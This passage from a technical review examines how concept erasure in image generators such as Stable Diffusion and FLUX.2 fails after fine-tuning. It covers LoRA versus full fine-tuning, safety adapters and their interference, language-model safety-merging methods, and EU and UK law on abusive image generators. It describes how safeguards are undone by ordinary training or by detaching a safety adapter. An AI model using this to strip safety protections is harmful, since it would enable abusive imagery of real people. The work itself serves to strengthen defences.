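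Results on newer models are encouraging but limited. UCE's robustness on general data was 0.861 on SDXL, 0.850 on Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.910 on FLUX, compared with 0.603, 0.559 and 0.682 for ESD. Alam and colleagues did not report RECE on any of these models, so its first-place ranking is based only on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

*Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports that closed-form erasure is less effective on SDXL than on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In SPQR, however, UCE's safety score was slightly higher on SDXL, at 0.944 compared with 0.926. Both results could be true if unedited SDXL produces less unsafe content on the benchmark's prompts. Novello and Tonello propose SPACE, a closed-form method that also sets 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to zero. It improves erasure and resistance to adversarial prompts, but these improvements don't show whether the erasure survives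 fine-tuning.

### Repeating the erasure after fine-tuning

Closed-form edits are quick, so a company that fine-tunes models for its customers could repeat the erasure after each job. This may be the simplest remedy, because it requires no change to the training and no knowledge of the customer's pictures, although the company has to control the final step.

Alam and colleagues repeated the erasure after full fine-tuning on general data. This recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for Forget-Me-Not. They call the result preliminary.

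RECE's figure is puzzling because its robustness score implies that fine-tuning made the model safer, which would leave nothing to recover. The alternative reading of the score has the same problem, since RECE would go from 93.8% safe before fine-tuning to 98% after. The experiment is worth repeating with raw flagged rates and a check on whether the second erasure damages what the customer wanted the model to learn.

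### Whether LoRA is gentler than full fine-tuning

The other half of the proposal concerns how users fine-tune. In SPQR, six erasure methods were more robust after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. The advantage was large for EraseDiff, Scissorhands, STEREO, SalUn and ESD (0.22 to 0.54) and negligible for MACE. RECE scored 0.980 with either method, Forget-Me-Not was almost unchanged, and UCE, SPM and AdvUnlearn did worse with LoRA.

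The proposal's two recommendations don't always work together. UCE scored 0.942 after full fine-tuning and 0.819 after LoRA, so a developer who chose UCE and told users to train with LoRA would have gotten a lower score.

The profiles also differ in length. With 5,000 pictures and batches of 16, LoRA training ran for 1 to 3 passes through the data, or roughly 300 to 900 steps, and full fine-tuning ran for 10 to 20 passes, or roughly 3,100 to 6,300 steps. A method may therefore look more robust under LoRA only because it was fine-tuned for fewer steps.

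Every profile used a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the rate Li and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. Higher rates reduced robustness in the benchmark's own tests, so the comparison is biased against full fine-tuning. This makes the better scores of UCE, SPM and AdvUnlearn under full fine-tuning more striking.

Alam and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to its limited capacity, since a small adapter can disturb only a small part of the model. They tested this by varying the adapter's rank. The last column of the table shows the result of full fine-tuning for comparison.

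| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.981 | 0.942 | 0.867 | 0.684 |
| UCE | 0.923 | 0.819 | 0.671 | 0.942 |
| SPM | 0.742 | 0.571 | 0.398 | 0.684 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.194 | 0.087 | 0.061 | 0.159 |

Within LoRA, higher ranks consistently did more damage, including on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. This is good evidence for choosing a low rank if the adapter can still learn the new pictures well enough. But capacity doesn't explain all the results in the table, because UCE, SPM and AdvUnlearn held up better under full fine-tuning, which has the most capacity, than under LoRA at rank 16.

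The form of the safety change may matter as much as the form of the fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that LoRA fine-tuning did far more damage when the erasure was itself a LoRA adapter, possibly because one small adapter can learn to cancel another. SPM fits this pattern because its erasure is also a small adapter. UCE may fit it too. Its formula can be rearranged to give the change it makes:

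W − W0 = W0 [Σ (c′ − c)cᵀ] (Σ ccᵀ + Σ ppᵀ)⁻¹

As before, c′ is the replacement for c, and p are the vectors to preserve. The rank of this change is at most the number of text vectors that UCE erases. If that number is small, a LoRA adapter on the same matrices could cancel the change exactly.

But even if fine-tuning can cancel an edit, it won't necessarily do so. RECE's changes are also low-rank when it erases few vectors, and it was just as robust under LoRA. Suriyakumar and colleagues saw no re-emergence when they trained LoRA adapters on UCE models, and only a little after full fine-tuning, the opposite of the SPQR result. Their test used celebrities, so the type of content may explain the difference.

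The experiments in *Erased but Recoverable* are closer to a fair comparison, because DreamBooth and LoRA training both ran for 200 steps on the same pictures. LoRA undid much less of the erasure than DreamBooth did for guns erased with ESD, but the two differed little for nudity, whether it was erased with ESD or UCE.

These results suggest that when the erasure is spread across many weights, LoRA often undoes less of it, especially at a low rank and with short training. They don't show that LoRA is safe in general, because ESD's erasure of celebrities almost disappeared after 1,000 steps of LoRA training.

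In a controlled comparison, researchers could apply ESD to all the weights in one copy of a model and as a LoRA adapter in another, adjusting the strength until both had the same flagged rate. They would then fine-tune copies of each edited model, either fully or with LoRA at several ranks, using the same pictures and a suitable learning rate for each method. Fine-tuning an unedited model in the same ways would show how much the new style alone changes the flagged rate.

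The test should compare runs that have learned the new pictures equally well, as measured on pictures held back from training, rather than runs with the same number of steps. If LoRA then left less unsafe content with both kinds of erasure, LoRA itself would be gentler. If it did so only when the erasure covered all the weights, the deciding factor would be how the changes made by erasure and fine-tuning match. If the difference disappeared, LoRA's apparent advantage would come from learning less.

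## Whether a safety adapter works on weights it was not trained with

A finished Modular LoRA model adds the safety adapter ΔS and the fine-tuning adapter ΔF to the base weights W0, but neither adapter was trained on that combination. Kim and colleagues infer from low rates of flagged images that the two adapters barely interfere with each other. If other adapters do interfere, storing ΔS separately keeps the safety adapter unchanged but doesn't keep the model safe.

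### Exact addition within a layer

Within one layer, the adapters add exactly. For an input x,

(W0 + ΔS + ΔF)x = W0x + ΔSx + ΔFx

The safety adapter contributes the same ΔSx whether or not the task adapter is attached. The next layer is different, because both adapters have already changed its input. Take two layers with nothing between them, and write S₁, S₂, F₁ and F₂ for the parts of the adapters in each layer. The output is

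(W₂ + S₂ + F₂)(W₁ + S₁ + F₁)x

Multiplying this out gives two terms that occurred in neither training run. In S₂F₁x, the safety adapter acts on features that the task adapter has altered, and in F₂S₁x the roles are reversed.

If each adapter's contribution is a tenth the size of the base layer's, each of these cross-terms is about a hundredth of it, so a single pair of layers has little effect. But a network with 16 adapted layers has 120 pairs, and real networks have non-linear steps between layers. The generator runs dozens of times per picture, each time on a latent that both adapters have influenced. The cross-terms grow with the product of the adapters' strengths, so doubling both strengths makes the cross-terms four times as large.

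A safety adapter confined to the key and value matrices in Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers gets the same inputs as in training if the task adapter leaves the text encoder unchanged. Its effect on the picture can still change, because the queries come from the image, which the task adapter can alter.

### Measures of conflict and what they miss

Researchers usually compare two adapters by their cosine similarity, which treats each weight change as one long list of numbers:

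cos(ΔS, ΔF) = ⟨ΔS, ΔF⟩ / (‖ΔS‖ ‖ΔF‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. A value of 1 means the adapters change the weights in the same direction, −1 means they change them in opposite directions, and 0 means the changes are orthogonal. Another measure is sign disagreement, the share of entries that one adapter raises and the other lowers.

A small example shows how these measures relate to safety. Suppose a layer handles two numbers, the amount of erased content and the amount of cartoon style. The base layer passes both through unchanged, and the input is (1, 1). The safety adapter, with rows (−1, 0) and (0, 0), removes the erased content, so the output becomes (0, 1). The table adds three possible task adapters.

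| Task adapter | Rows of ΔF | Output with both adapters | Cosine with ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | 0 |
| B | (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 1.5) | −0.77 |
| C | (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.5) | (0.6, 1.5) | 0 |

Adapter A strengthens the style and leaves the erasure intact. Adapter B cancels 60% of the erasure, and both measures detect this because its top-left entry has the opposite sign to the safety adapter's. Adapter C brings back just as much content by turning style into erased content, through an entry that the safety adapter doesn't change. Neither measure detects this, since the cosine is zero and no signs disagree. A strongly negative cosine is a warning, but a cosine of zero doesn't guarantee safety, even within one layer.

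### How much image adapters overlap

The best measurements come from work on combining adapters that each add a person, object or style. In *Modular Customization of Diffusion Models via Blockwise-Parameterized Low-Rank Adaptation*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained ten adapters on different concepts and compared every combination. The cosine similarity between adapters was clearly above zero in many layers and reached 0.3 in some. About half of the parameters had sign conflicts when two adapters were merged, and nearly all did when ten were merged.

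If every sign were random, two adapters would disagree on 50% of entries, and ten would fail to agree unanimously on 99.8%, so the sign figures are less worrying than they seem. The cosine figures are better evidence of overlap, because unrelated changes to thousands of weights should have a similarity close to zero. But a positive cosine means that two adapters change the weights in partly the same direction, while the danger for a safety adapter is a negative cosine, and none of the ten adapters was built to erase anything.

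*LILAC* (2026) reports a similar overlap in a newer image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit. Adapters trained independently on different people had an average overlap of 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1, 5.3 times the level expected by chance. The scale has no negative values, so it doesn't show whether adapters reinforce each other or cancel out.

Zhu and colleagues trace part of the interference to the words that adapters share. They trained one adapter on Harry Potter and another on Thanos, a film villain. With either adapter attached, the prompt "man" produced men who looked like that adapter's character, and merging the two gave each character features of the other. Training had changed how the model draws men in general instead of adding a separate person. A nudity adapter and a portrait adapter could interfere in the same way, since both change how the model draws people. Modular LoRA got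 some of its best results on Pokémon pictures, which would not test for this kind of interference.

Their remedy, BlockLoRA, has two parts. During training, it sets random entries of the adapter's output to zero, which makes it harder for the adapter to rely on the model's existing idea of a man. It also gives each adapter its own block of rows in the weight matrix:

ΔWᵢ = (Mᵢ ⊙ Bᵢ)Aᵢ

The mask Mᵢ is 1 in the rows that belong to adapter i and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. No two adapters share a row, so their cosine similarity is zero and no signs conflict. Zhu and colleagues merged adapters for 15 people, objects, scenes and styles this way while keeping each recognisable.

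Using separate rows for safety would also rule out adapter C in the example, because C writes into the safety adapter's row. However, the next layer still mixes all the rows. A safety adapter limited to a few rows might also erase less, since information about the concept can pass through the other rows. Everyone also has to agree on the rows before training, and adapters already shared online were trained without such an agreement.

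### Orthogonal adapters can still interfere

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, tested whether orthogonality itself helps. They trained 30 adapters on SDXL, one for each subject in the DreamBooth collection, and combined every pair in three ways. The first was plain addition. The second randomly dropped half of each adapter's output entries. The third did the same but also ensured that the two adapters never used the same entry, which made their outputs exactly orthogonal.

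Five people judged which pictures showed both subjects better. They preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3% of comparisons, probably mainly because the orthogonal version drops entries, which lowered image quality. The fair test of orthogonality compares the two versions that drop entries, and the judges preferred the orthogonal one in only 52.7% of those comparisons. *LILAC* likewise found that ordinary adapters did as well as or better than orthogonal ones at every rank from 16 to 512.

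These results show that removing overlap within each layer helps little when the goal is to display two subjects together, as one would expect from cross-terms between layers. Overlap could still be harmful.

Jeong, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging*, give another reason, based on image classifiers. Most of the directions in their eight adapters were roughly independent, yet simply adding the adapters together kept only about 64% of the accuracy they had separately. Accuracy depended much more on some directions than on others, and a single cosine weights them all equally. Reweighting the directions raised the figure to 76%. For a safety adapter, a small conflict in a sensitive direction could matter more than a large one elsewhere.

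Zhang and colleagues also found that an adapter's subject remained recognisable even when they dropped 90% of the adapter's output entries, although image quality fell. If a safety adapter is equally redundant, a task adapter could disturb much of it without undoing the erasure. But an erasure that works in only 90% of pictures may not count as a success, even though a subject that is 90% recognisable does.

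### SPM, a safety adapter built to be moved

The idea of training a safety adapter once and attaching it to other models is older than Modular LoRA. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, a paper published at CVPR 2024, introduced SPM (concept-semipermeable membrane). Each SPM erases one concept and adds only two vectors to a layer:

y = Wx + (r · x)s

The vector r determines how strongly the layer responds to its input, and s is the resulting change to the output. Together they form a rank-one LoRA adapter, which increases the model's size by about 0.05%.

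Training uses a target much like ESD's to suppress the concept, together with a second loss called latent anchoring. At each step, the method samples text vectors c and asks the model to predict the same noise for them with the SPM as without it. It chooses a vector with probability proportional to

(1 − |cos(c, e)|)^α

where e is the erased concept's text vector. Distant concepts come up often, so the SPM learns to leave them alone. Close synonyms come up rarely, which lets the erasure extend to them.

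At generation time, a mechanism called facilitated transport multiplies each SPM's output by a factor γ that depends on the prompt. This factor is the larger of two scores: the similarity between the prompt and the SPM's target concept in CLIP's text space, and the share of the concept's tokens that appear in the prompt. A long prompt that ends "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 but a token score of 1, so the Van Gogh SPM works at full strength. The same SPM stays mostly inactive for a prompt about Picasso.

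Both safeguards reduce interference, but they also weaken the erasure. After erasure, a classifier labeled 79% of the images as a neutral alternative rather than Mickey Mouse when neither safeguard was in place, and 13.5% when both were. The distortion of Snoopy, which should have stayed the same, fell from an FID of 103.5 to 31.3. Lyu and colleagues argue from sample images that Mickey is gone in both cases and that the scores reflect changes to the background. Human ratings would have been a better check.

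The transfer test addresses a question close to the one Modular LoRA raises. Lyu and colleagues trained SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and attached them, without further training, to version 1.5 and to three popular community models, Chilloutmix, Realistic Vision and Dreamshaper-8. Other people fine-tuned these community models with no safety adapter attached. Adding an SPM therefore produces a model that resembles W0 + ΔS + ΔF, except that ΔF may cover all the weights.

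In the published samples, the SPMs removed their concepts from all these models and left other content largely unchanged. An SPM against nudity also worked on community models. This is encouraging because these models differ more from the base model than one with a small task adapter would. However, the main evidence is selected images rather than detection rates, so it shows that transfer can work but not how often it fails. SPM's middling robustness in the SPQR benchmark doesn't answer this question, because that benchmark fine-tuned models after the erasure.

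### Several adapters at once

Lyu and colleagues report results for several safety adapters attached together. In the table, the Snoopy score measures how well images match the erased character, so lower is better. The FID columns measure how much images of concepts that should not change differ from the unedited model's.

| SPMs attached | Snoopy score | Pikachu FID | Legislator FID |
|---|---|---|---|
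| None | 74.4 | – | – |
| Snoopy | 55.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | 55.1 | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| Snoopy, Mickey and Spongebob | 53.7 | 33.2 | 20.7 |

The Snoopy adapter worked at least as well with two others attached as alone. The side effects added up, even for legislators, who are unrelated to cartoon characters. But all three adapters remove content, so they are unlikely to cancel one another. A task adapter adds content, so it could more easily cancel one of them.

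*DyME* (2025) also combines erasing adapters, attaching only those each request needs. It treats interference between them as a serious problem and trains them under orthogonality constraints on the cross-attention matrices. It also describes LoRA-Switch, which avoids interference by activating one adapter at a time during generation. That would be a poor choice for a safety adapter because the adapter would be off for part of the generation of every image.

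No published study appears to have tested one safety adapter with several task adapters attached. Researchers could easily do this by attaching between zero and five task adapters to the same model, with and without the safety adapter, and recording how often images are flagged at several adapter strengths. If the cross-terms matter, protection should weaken faster at high strengths than it would if the adapters' effects simply added up.

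### A different version of the base model

An adapter can be attached only to a model that has matrices of the right shape in the right places. *ForceForget* (2026) trains a safety adapter for the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion, but the researchers could not apply it directly to FLUX. FLUX's attention layers mix text and image, so the text features in later layers depend on the image, and a safety adapter there would not have stable inputs.

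An adapter can be converted to work on a closely related model. *LoRA-X* (2025) matches each part of an adapter to the most similar part of the new model and projects it onto the new weights, with no further training. Style adapters moved this way from SDXL to the related model SSD-1B scored about as well as adapters trained directly on SSD-1B. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) extends the idea to versions of SDXL and SSD-1B that need only four generation steps. Transfer worked better between versions of the same model than between different models.

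Erasure seems to transfer between models less well than style does. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, studied fast models made by training a "student" to reproduce a slower "teacher" model's output in one to four steps. They tried erasing unsafe content from the teacher before making the student, transferring the teacher's erasure to the student, and erasing directly in the student. All three were significantly less effective than erasure in the full-step teacher.

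Ziv and Sharif found that the speed-up and the erasure change the weights in mostly orthogonal directions, rather than opposing ones. They point instead to how the student works. A small change to its weights or input can drastically alter its next step, and it has few steps in which to correct an error. The direction that represents the concept has also rotated and grown longer, so an erasure method targets the wrong direction.

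This is the clearest evidence that two weight changes can be nearly orthogonal and still combine badly. It is weaker evidence against moving adapters between models, because erasing directly in the student also worked poorly. DICE, a method Ziv and Sharif designed for students, reduced the unsafe rate on FLUX Schnell to 4.6%, compared with at least 16.1% for the earlier methods they tested. A developer who releases a fast version of a model should therefore retrain the safety adapter for it, or at least test it again.

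### Correcting the task update in language models

Researchers on language models have also tried changing the task adapter after training so that it fits the safety change. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the difference between a model with safety training and one without it, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. In each layer, they compute

CΔF, where C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

This mainly keeps the part of the task update that lies in the directions V changed most. If CΔF is too dissimilar to ΔF in a layer, CΔF replaces ΔF in that layer.

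Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, raised its harmfulness score from 1.06 to 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. Safe LoRA lowered the score to 1.09, and general ability improved from 5.06 to 5.62 out of 10. On a summarising task, correcting about 11% of the layers gave the best balance between safety and task performance, and correcting more reduced task performance. Llama-3-8B needed corrections in about 35% of its layers.

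Hsu and colleagues suggest using the method for image generators but did not test it, and there is reason to doubt it would work. In a language model, V contains all the changes that turned a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, so a useful task update may well lie in similar directions. In an image generator, V would contain only the erasure. If V erased nudity, for example, keeping only the part of a cartoon-style update that lies in similar directions would discard most of the style.

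The method also ignores the sign of an update. In the simplest case, where V has rank one, it gives an update equal to −V a perfect similarity score and leaves it in place, although adding that update to the safe model restores the unsafe one. Kim and colleagues believe ordinary fine-tuning produces updates of this kind.

*SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) uses the same similarity test, but instead of correcting the layers that fail, it mixes the fine-tuning update ΔF with the update ΔS from a separate safety adapter, giving αΔF + (1 − α)ΔS. The safety adapter is trained on harmful requests paired with safe answers. Averaged across four models and two tasks, the share of requests in one test set that received harmful answers was 23.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, 16.4% with Safe LoRA and 8.9% with SafeMERGE. Task accuracy with SafeMERGE was never more than half a point below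 that of ordinary fine-tuning, and was often higher. A stricter threshold mixes more layers, which improves safety but lowers task accuracy.

### A temporary adapter during the user's training

*Jailbreak to Protect* (Ham, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model method most similar to Modular LoRA. Before the user's training, the provider attaches a temporary adapter that makes the model answer harmful requests. The user's adapter trains alongside it, and the provider then removes the temporary adapter and merges in a safety adapter. Because the model already complies with harmful requests during training, the user's adapter receives almost no gradient that would weaken safety. Modular LoRA relies on the same principle when it detaches ΔS.

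The merging step first removes from the safety adapter most of what overlaps with the user's adapter, then averages the two. The table shows what each part contributed for Llama-3-8B, trained on mathematics problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in.

| Temporary adapter | Safety adapter | Harmful answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Yes | None | 18.0 | 75.4 |
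| Yes | Merged as it is | 4.7 | 74.0 |
| Yes | Merged without the overlap | 8.4 | 77.5 |
| No | Merged as it is | 9.6 | 67.3 |
| No | Merged without the overlap | 21.8 | 56.6 |

The temporary adapter accounts for most of the improvement, so the results support switching safety off during the user's training. With the temporary adapter, removing the overlap raised task accuracy by 3.5 points but nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, so some of the protection was evidently in the directions that the two adapters shared. Without it, removing the overlap lowered accuracy and increased the rate of harmful answers. Ham and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to harmful updates already stored in the user's adapter, but that does not explain the drop in accuracy.

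When the user's data were entirely harmless, 8.7% of answers were harmful with the full method, compared with 33.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Task accuracy was also higher, at 76.0% instead of 70.6%.

The loss of ability may not be as small in image generators. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that language models keep their general ability after such corrections because safety training mainly controls when a model refuses, and solving a mathematics problem requires no refusal. Erasing nudity from an image generator changes how it draws bodies rather than making it refuse requests. A portrait adapter also changes how the generator draws bodies, so both adapters may need the directions they share. Removing the overlap from the task adapter instead of the safety adapter would favour safety, but would probably weaken the likeness or style that the user wanted.

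## Who decides whether the safety adapter is attached

A safety adapter protects a model only while it is attached, even if it combines well with other adapters. Modular LoRA also requires someone to detach the adapter during fine-tuning, and that person must have the unprotected base model W0. A company that keeps W0 private can detach the adapter itself, but a developer who releases weights must choose between two forms of release.

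If the developer releases W0 and the safety adapter ΔS as separate files, users can train without ΔS, as the modular method requires, but anyone can also leave it off afterward. If the developer releases only the merged weights W0 + ΔS, nobody can simply leave the adapter off, but users can't train without it, and ordinary fine-tuning can still gradually undo the erasure.

The dilemma applies only while the unprotected weights are private. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been public since 2022, so releasing a separate safety adapter for it exposes no weights that weren't already available. For a new model, the risk of releasing W0 depends on what harmful images W0 can produce, and is lower if the developer filtered the pre-training data well.

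A developer could partly avoid the dilemma by releasing only W0 + ΔS and training task adapters for users on the private W0. The user would receive only ΔF and add it to the released weights, giving W0 + ΔS + ΔF, as in Modular LoRA. No published study appears to have tested this arrangement. Users would have to upload their pictures, and the dilemma would remain for those who preferred to train on their own computers.

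### A company that fine-tunes on its own servers

The separate adapter suits this setting best, as Kim and colleagues intended, because the company controls both the training and the finished model.

The main new risk is that someone forgets to reattach the adapter. In tests, the fine-tuned base model without a safety adapter produced nudity in 50.8% of images, compared with 17.1% for an ESD model after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning. Forgetting the adapter is therefore much worse than never using the separate-adapter method. A company can guard against this by testing every finished model on a fixed set of prompts before customers can use it.

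Hardened weights have no such step to forget. They also suit a company that fine-tunes another developer's model and has no access to W0.

Changing a generator's weights doesn't switch off filters on the finished images, so these filters add a separate layer of protection. According to the model card for *FLUX.2 [dev]*, its developer, Black Forest Labs, screens prompts, uploaded pictures and finished images on its paid service for the related FLUX.2 [pro]. Some of the filters come from Hive and Microsoft.

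A rough calculation shows why a company would want both a filter and a stable erasure. The combined detector that Alam and colleagues tested missed 11% of unsafe images. If a company's filter missed the same share and 17.1% of generated images were unsafe, about 1.9% of all generated images would be unsafe and get through. If 6.1% were unsafe, the rate Modular LoRA achieved with ESD, about 0.7% would get through. The filter would also block some harmless images.

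### A well-meaning user with downloaded weights

A separate safety adapter helps well-meaning users only if they know to train without it and attach it afterwards. Software could do both by default, but people can still leave out the safety adapter when they share their work, because a task adapter is usually a separate file.

The case for hardened weights is strongest here, because they can protect a user who doesn't know that re-emergence can happen, as long as the developer has correctly guessed how people will train the model.

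Black Forest Labs builds its safeguards into the released weights. In *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026), the company describes filtering FLUX.2's pre-training data and then fine-tuning the model several times to suppress child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. For further fine-tuning and LoRA training, a company README recommends the "Base" versions of the smaller FLUX.2 [klein] models, which have not been modified to generate images in four steps. These versions already contain the safety change, so users who follow the advice start from weights that include it.

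Cinder, an outside testing firm, tried to get all five released FLUX.2 models and competing models to produce prohibited images, using about 3,800 prompts in total, and human labellers judged the results. According to Black Forest Labs, its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, and its safety fine-tuning had removed 77% to 98% of the vulnerabilities found in earlier versions.

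These results describe the models before users change them. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation could not directly measure robustness to deliberate modification, such as fine-tuning or added LoRA adapters, though it expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models. It doesn't discuss harmless fine-tuning. Strong results before release are weak evidence that safeguards will survive such fine-tuning. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, SDD erased nudity more thoroughly than ESD but lost more of that erasure after fine-tuning. Filtered pre-training data may give FLUX.2 some extra protection, but only a test after fine-tuning would show how much.

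Black Forest Labs also supplies filters with FLUX.2 [dev], and the licence requires users to run filters or review images by hand. The company may contact known deployers at random to check. The requirement is a sensible safeguard for well-meaning users, since the filter keeps working after fine-tuning if they leave it on. But it doesn't cover the smallest FLUX.2 models, which have an Apache 2.0 licence, a general software licence that doesn't require filters. The company expects its smaller models to be the ones people most often run on their own computers.

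NVIDIA, which offers a FLUX.2 model on its own site, also tells users to add content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and makes them responsible for using the model lawfully.

### A user who wants the erased content

Someone who runs an image generator on their own computer can leave off a separate safety adapter or a filter, so neither can stop that person from making unsafe images. Hardened weights can make retraining slower or less effective, but in ResAlign's tests, harm still rose when all the training pictures were unsafe.

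Hardening also stops working against this user if the developer releases the unprotected model, W0, so that well-meaning users can train in the modular way, because this user can then download W0 too.

The remaining controls are mostly outside the model. Black Forest Labs looks for abuse in the open developer community and sends takedown requests to sites and services that misuse its models, but it can't withdraw every copy of a model after release. It also reports that Hugging Face and CivitAI, which host shared models and adapters, are improving their moderation of unlawful uploads, such as adapters made to produce sexual images of people without their consent.

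Moderation based on an adapter's purpose would miss adapters that are made for harmless purposes but weaken safety. In the sneaker experiment by Kim and colleagues, an adapter trained on innocent photographs made an unprotected model more likely to produce nudity. A site could detect such adapters by attaching each upload to a standard model and comparing how often the model's images are flagged with and without it. That would take computing time, and the result might not hold for other models.

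### European rules on modified models

In the European Union, someone who fine-tunes a model seldom takes on the original developer's duties. The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, general-purpose models usually include text-to-image models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. A person who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then has to document only the changes and the new training data. If they don't know the original compute and can't estimate it, they use a third of a fixed threshold instead, according to the law firm Freshfields.

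Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than this limit. Training an early version of Stable Diffusion took more than 100,000 GPU-hours, and a third of that would be enough for at least 400,000 DreamBooth runs of five minutes each. Compute is a poor guide to how much safety a model has lost, since even very short training can bring erased content back. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

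Providers must also tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations, and these disclosures would be a natural place to report results after fine-tuning. But the European Commission notes that models under a free and open-source licence may be exempt. People who fine-tune open models may therefore have no right to information that paying customers of a closed model would get.

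A newer rule, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

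A company that puts a system on the market breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images. It also breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification". A person who uses a system breaks the ban only by trying to make such images, and the regulation expressly excludes accidental generation.

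How the ban applies to re-emergence could depend on whether harmless fine-tuning counts as a significant technical modification. It arguably does, because it changes the model's weights and requires data, hardware and some skill. But it can take minutes, and some developers recommend particular versions of their models for fine-tuning. If it doesn't count, a developer may have to show that an erasure survives common kinds of fine-tuning. A safety adapter released as a separate file would be in an even weaker position, because leaving it off requires no training. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

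A company that sells its own fine-tuned generator is probably subject to the ban as a provider, however little compute it used for fine-tuning. The ban applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market, and the one-third compute threshold concerns the duties for general-purpose models.

The ban covers only part of what developers erase. It doesn't apply to artists' styles, violence without sexual content, adult nudity that shows no identifiable person, or cartoonish adult bodies. Most of the images in the Modular LoRA tests would probably fall outside it. The closest case is the DreamBooth test on one person's face, for which Kim and colleagues withheld the results.

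### British law on image generators made for child abuse material

British law focuses on what the person who modifies a model intends or knows. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, which seems broad enough to include a LoRA adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

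Harmless fine-tuning doesn't appear to fit this description, because the person isn't adapting the model for that use. Someone accused of possessing or supplying a generator also has a defence if they can prove they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. A site that stores users' files commits no offence if it didn't know what a file was and removed it promptly after finding out.

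The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and "will not criminalise AI developers". It also describes a power to let approved organisations possess such models for testing, which could make it easier to study how safeguards fail.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act became law on 29 April 2026 and also creates an offence for generators of intimate images. Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals. In July 2026, the official text still marked the offence on child abuse image generators as not in force.

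### Who answers for content that returns

Suriyakumar and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a developer must "permanently and irrevocably erase" harmful concepts or whether responsibility passes to someone who brings them back by accident.

The main argument for holding the developer responsible is that it knows what it erased and how, and can test the model after typical fine-tuning once on behalf of all users. Users usually can't foresee the problem, because the model's ordinary pictures may look as good as before or better. A developer who invites people to fine-tune a model also can't easily claim that fine-tuning was unexpected, at least since researchers began publishing these results in 2024.

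The main argument for holding the fine-tuner responsible is that the fine-tuner controls the pictures used, the last change to the weights and whether anyone else gets the result. No developer can test every possible dataset, and a few tests may not predict the rest. For example, harmless training undid ESD's erasure of celebrities but not of Iron Man on the same model. No known method makes an erasure permanent, so strictly requiring developers to do so would in practice prohibit them from releasing weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that they used academic benchmarks and that more research is needed on how much the effect matters in real products.

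A rule that punished only broken safeguards would leave a developer who had never erased anything at less risk of penalties than one who had tried. The European ban avoids this by counting missing safeguards against the provider.

But the ban can leave nobody responsible when a model accidentally produces a realistic nude picture of a real person. Neither the developer nor the user has broken the ban if the developer's safeguards were reasonable and the user never sought an intimate image. The person depicted may still have remedies under national law, which the regulation does not affect.

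Making the developer and the fine-tuner each responsible for what they can check would be more workable than making one of them responsible for everything. The developer would test the model after several common kinds of harmless fine-tuning and publish how often its images were flagged before and after. The fine-tuner would test the finished model before sharing or selling it, and would be responsible for ignoring a poor result. Without the developer's figures, it is hard to blame a well-meaning fine-tuner for not checking for content the developer said it had suppressed.
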